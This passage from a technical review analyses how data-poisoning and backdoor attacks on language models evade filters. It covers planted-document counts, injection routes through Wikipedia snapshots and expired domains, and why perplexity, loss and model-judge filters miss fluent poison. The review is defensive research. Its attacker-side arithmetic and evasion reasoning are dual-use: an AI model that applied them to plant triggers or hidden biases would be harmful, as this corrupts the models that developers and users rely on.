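Randomising part of the scoring rule would prevent attackers from knowing the exact rule even if they knew everything else. This helps only if the random choice has a reasonable chance of including a measurement that exposes the poison. In the geometric example, randomising the cut-off would achieve little. Nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the mean, so any cut-off below 98 would discard almost everything. Poison at a distance of 98 would pass every usable cut-off and still shift the mean by 2.94 instead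 of 3. Measuring distance along a random direction would do no better, because in 10,000 dimensions that direction is almost at right angles to the one the attacker used. The planted points typically lie only about one standard deviation out along it, just like clean points.

Combining scores forces the attacker to satisfy several constraints at once, but it can also discard a lot of clean data. If five filters each independently discard 5% of the data, together they discard 23%. Choosing one of the five at random for each training run keeps the loss at 5%, but poison that only one of them can detect then has an 80% chance of getting through, which many attackers would accept.

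How well a combination works also depends on which scores it includes and how it combines them. In the experiments with small classifiers, adding the nearest-neighbour score to the others would have gained nothing, while distance along the line between class centres restricted the attacker in a way that total distance did not. When Li and colleagues replaced TraceGuard's procedure with an average of each pair's ranks on the six signs and removed the same number of pairs, five attacks kept success rates of 24% to 100%, compared with at most 3.2% under TraceGuard. Averaging can hide an attack that stands out on one measure but looks ordinary on the rest.

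Geiping and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't require finding the poison. During training, the developer repeatedly creates artificial poison and teaches the model to answer correctly despite it. The researchers report that this resists adaptive attacks and reduces accuracy less than earlier training defenses. A developer could use it alongside a filter to defend against planted backdoors. But the planted examples stay in the dataset, so it doesn't help a developer who must remove illegal images or private information.

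## Perplexity and loss scores against planted text

In the experiments with small classifiers, attackers planted poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Attacks on language models have worked with a far smaller share, so a filter that misses even a small part of the planted text may not stop such an attack.

### How much planted text an attack needs

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. In most runs they planted 0.1% of the tokens. They then gave the models the usual further training to make them helpful and harmless chatbots, and checked whether the effects of the planted text survived.

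| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeat a possibly confidential prompt when it contains a trigger | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
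| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or false claim, without any trigger | Consistent bias towards the chosen option |

The experiments tested smaller amounts only for the denial-of-service attack, which still clearly worked when 0.001% of the tokens were planted. Without the trigger, the poisoned models answered as fluently as clean models.

A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set, again to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much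 clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest models.

The two teams' results roughly agree on the amount of text needed. The planted documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens and 100 contained 168,000. In the 2024 experiments, the attack worked clearly with a million planted tokens but not with 100,000.

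The number of documents an attacker must plant in a large corpus depends heavily on whether the attack needs a fixed count or a fixed share. The table converts each amount into documents of 1,680 tokens.

| Amount needed | Documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens | Documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 250 | 250 |
| 0.001% of tokens | 1,500 | 89,000 |
| 0.1% of tokens | 155,000 | 8.9 million |

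The largest training set in the 2025 experiments had 260 billion tokens, so the last column is an extrapolation.

### Why high recall may not be enough

If an attack works whenever 250 planted documents survive, and a filter has recall r, the attacker must plant

n = 250 / (1 − r)

documents. That is 2,500 for a recall of 90% and 25,000 for a recall of 99%. Even 25,000 documents would contain only 42 million tokens, or 0.00028% of a corpus of 15 trillion. A filter that discards a fifth of the corpus and has a recall of 90% has a lift of 4.5, but it would not stop an attacker who planted 2,500 documents.

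Filtering still makes the attack harder. If an attacker plants only 250 documents, a filter with 60% recall leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments. The attacker has to know roughly how strong the filter is, or plant many more documents than necessary.

The formula assumes that each planted document has the same chance of passing, but documents that one attacker wrote in the same way tend to pass or fail together. An average recall of 90% across ten attacks could mean that the filter catches every document from nine of them and none from the tenth, so the tenth attacker would need only 250 documents.

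### How outsiders' text enters a corpus

Zhang and colleagues cite *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and others, as evidence that outsiders can plant text on this scale. One route is Wikipedia, which regularly publishes copies of its articles for download. A malicious edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy, even if an editor soon corrects the page. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model, so the attacker could have controlled just under 0.3% of that data.

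Poisoned text in Wikipedia is especially hard to catch because developers treat Wikipedia as clean. CCNet's n-gram models were trained on Wikipedia, so a passage planted in the copy they trained on would get a low perplexity wherever it appeared. Developers may also filter Wikipedia less strictly than other sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

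Image datasets distributed as links have a different weakness, because whoever buys an expired domain decides which images later users download from it. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Carlini and colleagues calculated that about $60 would have bought enough expired domains to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 image-text pairs. LAION filtered pairs by similarity score when it built the dataset, so a replacement image avoids the filter unless the user scores the pair again.

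*Anti-AI in the Wild* also reports that planted material is already in circulation. Some opponents of AI run services that feed crawlers endless pages of nonsense, or text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl contained 564 distinct documents from three of these sites, and one page had reached FineWeb. So few pages may not have affected any model, but they show that such material can reach pretraining data.

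One of the services produces code, and two thirds of its documents had faults such as invented facts or broken logic. A public pipeline for curating code kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of real code. If planted code is rare, this is a lift of about 1.3. The pipeline mainly checks format and structure, so it cannot determine whether the code is correct.

### Planted text with low perplexity

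Most measurements of perplexity and loss filters come from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), contractors who supply such examples slip in answers that advertise a shop. With 25 planted answers, or 0.25% of the training set, the model advertised the shop in 69.4% of its answers on the chosen task. A second model trained on the first one's answers did so in 76.9% of its own.

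Chaudhari and colleagues measured perplexity with a 27-billion-parameter language model. The average perplexity was 7.8 for the planted answers and 14.1 for the benign ones. They gave no sample size or spread, so we can't calculate the lift of a particular cut-off. But a filter that discards high-perplexity text would probably remove a smaller share of the planted answers than of the benign ones, which means a lift below 1.

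The planted answers score low because a language model wrote them. A model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, and another model trained on similar text will usually assign them a high probability too. People choose less predictable words and make mistakes. An advertisement adds only a few unlikely tokens to an otherwise predictable answer. Part of the gap may also come from the subject matter, because the benign answers came from other examples in the training set.

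A developer could reverse the filter and discard the text with the lowest perplexity. To estimate how much clean text this would remove, suppose that the logarithm of perplexity is normally distributed for both planted and clean answers, with means at the logarithms of 7.8 and 14.1 respectively and an invented standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the training set has 10,000 answers, 25 of them planted.

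| Answers discarded | Planted answers removed | Planted answers left | Benign answers removed | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% with the highest perplexity | 0 or 1 | 24 or 25 | About 2,000 | 0.1 |
| 20% with the lowest perplexity | 16 | 9 | 1,984 | 3.2 |

The reversed filter finds most of the planted answers, but it discards 124 benign answers for each one. Many of those would be clear, conventional answers that the developer wants to keep. Applied to web text, the same rule would discard the journalism and other well-written text that CCNet put in its lowest-perplexity band. An attacker who expected the rule could also evade it easily by planting text with ordinary perplexity.

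Even the nine planted answers left in this example might be too many. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) planted ten examples among 1,000 and made a 14-billion-parameter model recommend a particular textbook in about 79% of relevant answers. The planted examples contained worked solutions with correct final answers, and the researchers had altered only the reasoning. Training on the poisoned collection also improved the model's scores on mathematics and science tests, so a developer would have had reason to use the collection.

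*Thought-Transfer* tested perplexity as a defence by comparing 100 planted examples with 100 clean ones. A cut-off that removed 15% of the planted examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. If planted examples are rare, this gives a lift of 0.83, although with such small samples the result is also consistent with a lift of 1. In the training set of 1,000 examples, ten of them planted, this cut-off would remove one or two planted examples and about 178 clean ones.

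Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedParrot*, tested every possible perplexity cut-off against a different attack, which makes a model reproduce a copyrighted passage that was never in its training data. They fine-tuned models on about 40,000 short book excerpts, 2% of them planted. Any cut-off that removed most of the planted excerpts also removed most of the clean ones, and the same was true with a second scoring model. A filter that discards more than half of a collection can't have a lift above 2, and the similar curves for planted and clean text suggest that the actual lift was much closer to 1.

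### Loss during training

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so a perplexity filter is a loss filter that uses a fixed scoring model. A developer can instead use the loss of the model being trained on the poisoned data. Wan and others suggested discarding the examples with the highest loss, assuming that a model learns its ordinary task faster than it learns the planted behaviour.

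Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested this on poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or group of people. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, 100 of them planted. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the planted examples, a lift of 0.96. With so few planted examples, chance alone could change the 48% by about ten percentage points either way, so the filter did no better than random removal. The 52 planted examples left would make up 1.04% of the remaining data, up from 1%.

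Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the planted refusals were easy to learn because the model already knew how to refuse harmful requests. Zhao and Wressnegger's defence for image classifiers assumes that a model becomes confident about poisoned examples sooner than about clean ones, which is the opposite of Wan's assumption. Neither assumption would have helped much against the planted refusals, because a filter that discarded the low-loss half of the data would have removed only 52% of them.

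### Garbled text and repeated phrases

Perplexity works much better against crude poison. Suppose half of a document's tokens are ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, and the other half are random tokens with a probability of 1/100,000 each. The document's perplexity is the square root of 20 × 100,000, or about 1,400, far above that of ordinary prose. The documents Souly and colleagues planted contained long stretches of gibberish, so a perplexity filter might have removed most of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise thought such filters might detect their denial-of-service documents, but they expected their context-extraction and belief-manipulation documents to pass most filters because these were in ordinary English. They did not test either prediction.

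*Winter Soldier* (2025) tested filters on pretraining poison meant to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone had trained a model on it. The researchers did not try to disguise the planted text, and an existing quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. They concluded that a perplexity filter could remove it too. They reported an average perplexity of 8.6 for the text, which is hard to interpret. On the usual scale, that would mean the text was about as fluent as the planted advertisements. If 8.6 is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, the perplexity is about 5,400, which would support their conclusion.

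Perplexity can also be harder to fool than rules about format. The filter described earlier caught almost all of one kind of nonsense page by responding to the nonsense itself. By contrast, *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that a small formatting change raised the share of nonsense pages that survived a rule-based curation pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%. Attackers therefore need fluent text to get past a perplexity filter, but language models have made such text easy to produce.

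Other label-free scores can exploit a feature that a particular attack depends on. The planted excerpts in the copyright attack all contained fragments of the same passage, so *PoisonedParrot* looked for repeated three-word phrases. An excerpt's score is the largest number x for which at least x of its phrases each appear in at least x other excerpts. If an excerpt's five phrases appear in 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 other excerpts, its score is 3, because four phrases appear in at least three others but only three appear in at least four.

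Against the stronger versions of the attack, discarding high-scoring excerpts removed more than 85% of the planted excerpts and less than 20% of the clean ones. With 2% of the excerpts planted, that gives a lift of at least about 4. Filtering this way would leave at most 120 of 800 planted excerpts, or about 0.4% of the remaining collection. The attack became less effective when the planted share fell from 2% to 1%, so it might fail at 0.4%. But the score worked less well against weaker versions of the attack, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade it by avoiding exact repetition. A developer would also have to know which kind of attack to look for.

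### Filters that read the text

Filters that analyze what the text says can also miss planted examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared three text anomaly detectors with a language model that judged the quality of each example. The attack was meant to extract private training data, and its planted examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. Most configurations found none of them, and the best, an anomaly detector, reached an F1 of 0.378.

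*Thought-Transfer* had somewhat more success with a large model that rated how consistent each example's reasoning was. At a cut-off that removed 14% of clean examples, this method removed 41% of one version of the planted examples and 18% of a second version, which blended the planted material more smoothly into the reasoning. The lifts are about 2.9 and 1.3, which are better than for perplexity but too low to remove most of the poison without also removing too many clean examples.

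Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that reading the text may not be enough, in *Phantom Transfer*. They fine-tuned four models on up to 52,000 ordinary questions with short, harmless-looking answers. The answers were meant to make the models favour a target, which was the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. Filters had already removed the examples that visibly favoured the target. After training, the models still often named it when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader.

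The team then tried to clean the data with 11 defences. A language model given a full description of the attack and its target flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the planted examples. Without that description, it flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. Four label-free detectors looked for anomalies in embeddings, but after each had filtered the data, the smaller version of GPT-4.1 still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the same poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

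Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the effect more. GPT-4.1 then named the target in 8% to 60% of answers, compared with 33% to 80% when the team removed a tenth of the examples at random. Because the trait survived rewriting, it can't depend entirely on particular words. Draganov and colleagues suggest that it spreads through subtle patterns of wording and framing that different models associate with the same target, but they have not identified those patterns.

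Filters given a description of the attack or labelled examples also failed against fluent poison, so this weakness is not limited to label-free scores such as perplexity. The filters did work against cruder poison. For example, the language model judge caught every planted example in two datasets, one with an unusual trigger word and one that gave the model Hitler's persona.

The *Phantom Transfer* experiments were also unusually favourable to the attacker. In most of them, every training example was planted, so removing 6% could hardly have stopped the attack. When the team mixed planted and clean examples, the effect depended on the planted share, so 2,000 planted examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone posting pages on the web could not reach such a share of a pretraining corpus. The attack is a more realistic danger for a developer who gets a whole fine-tuning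 dataset from one supplier.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fluent planted text should also have low perplexity in pretraining data, because perplexity depends only on the text and the scoring model. Perplexity may separate planted text from clean text even less well in a web crawl, which includes keyword lists and broken pages with very high perplexity. Discarding the third of the crawl with the highest perplexity would therefore rarely remove fluent planted text. The exact lifts will differ because they depend on the clean data used for comparison.

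The result for training loss is less likely to carry over to pretraining. If Al Mamun and colleagues are right, their filter failed because the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests. A model at the start of pretraining has not learned this, so planted text might have a more distinctive loss.

It is also unclear how much planted text a filter can safely leave. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests on a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share. *Phantom Transfer* found that share mattered more than number for a different kind of attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data strengthened the effect of the poison. One model adopted a planted persona in 39% to 61% of tests when 2% to 15% of its fine-tuning examples were planted, but in less than 5% when the share was 60% or more. If this pattern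 holds elsewhere, an incomplete filter could make an attack more effective. Removing 90% of the planted examples from a collection that is 60% poison would reduce their share to 13%, which is within the range where the persona appeared most often.

The evidence that a few hundred documents are enough to poison pretraining comes from attacks that use gibberish, which perplexity should detect. Zhang and colleagues tested their fluent attacks only at 0.1% of the tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model with planted text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. This attack does not need gibberish, and its success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on, but those examples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data.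 Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so an attacker may need to plant more fluent text early in a long training run than near the end.
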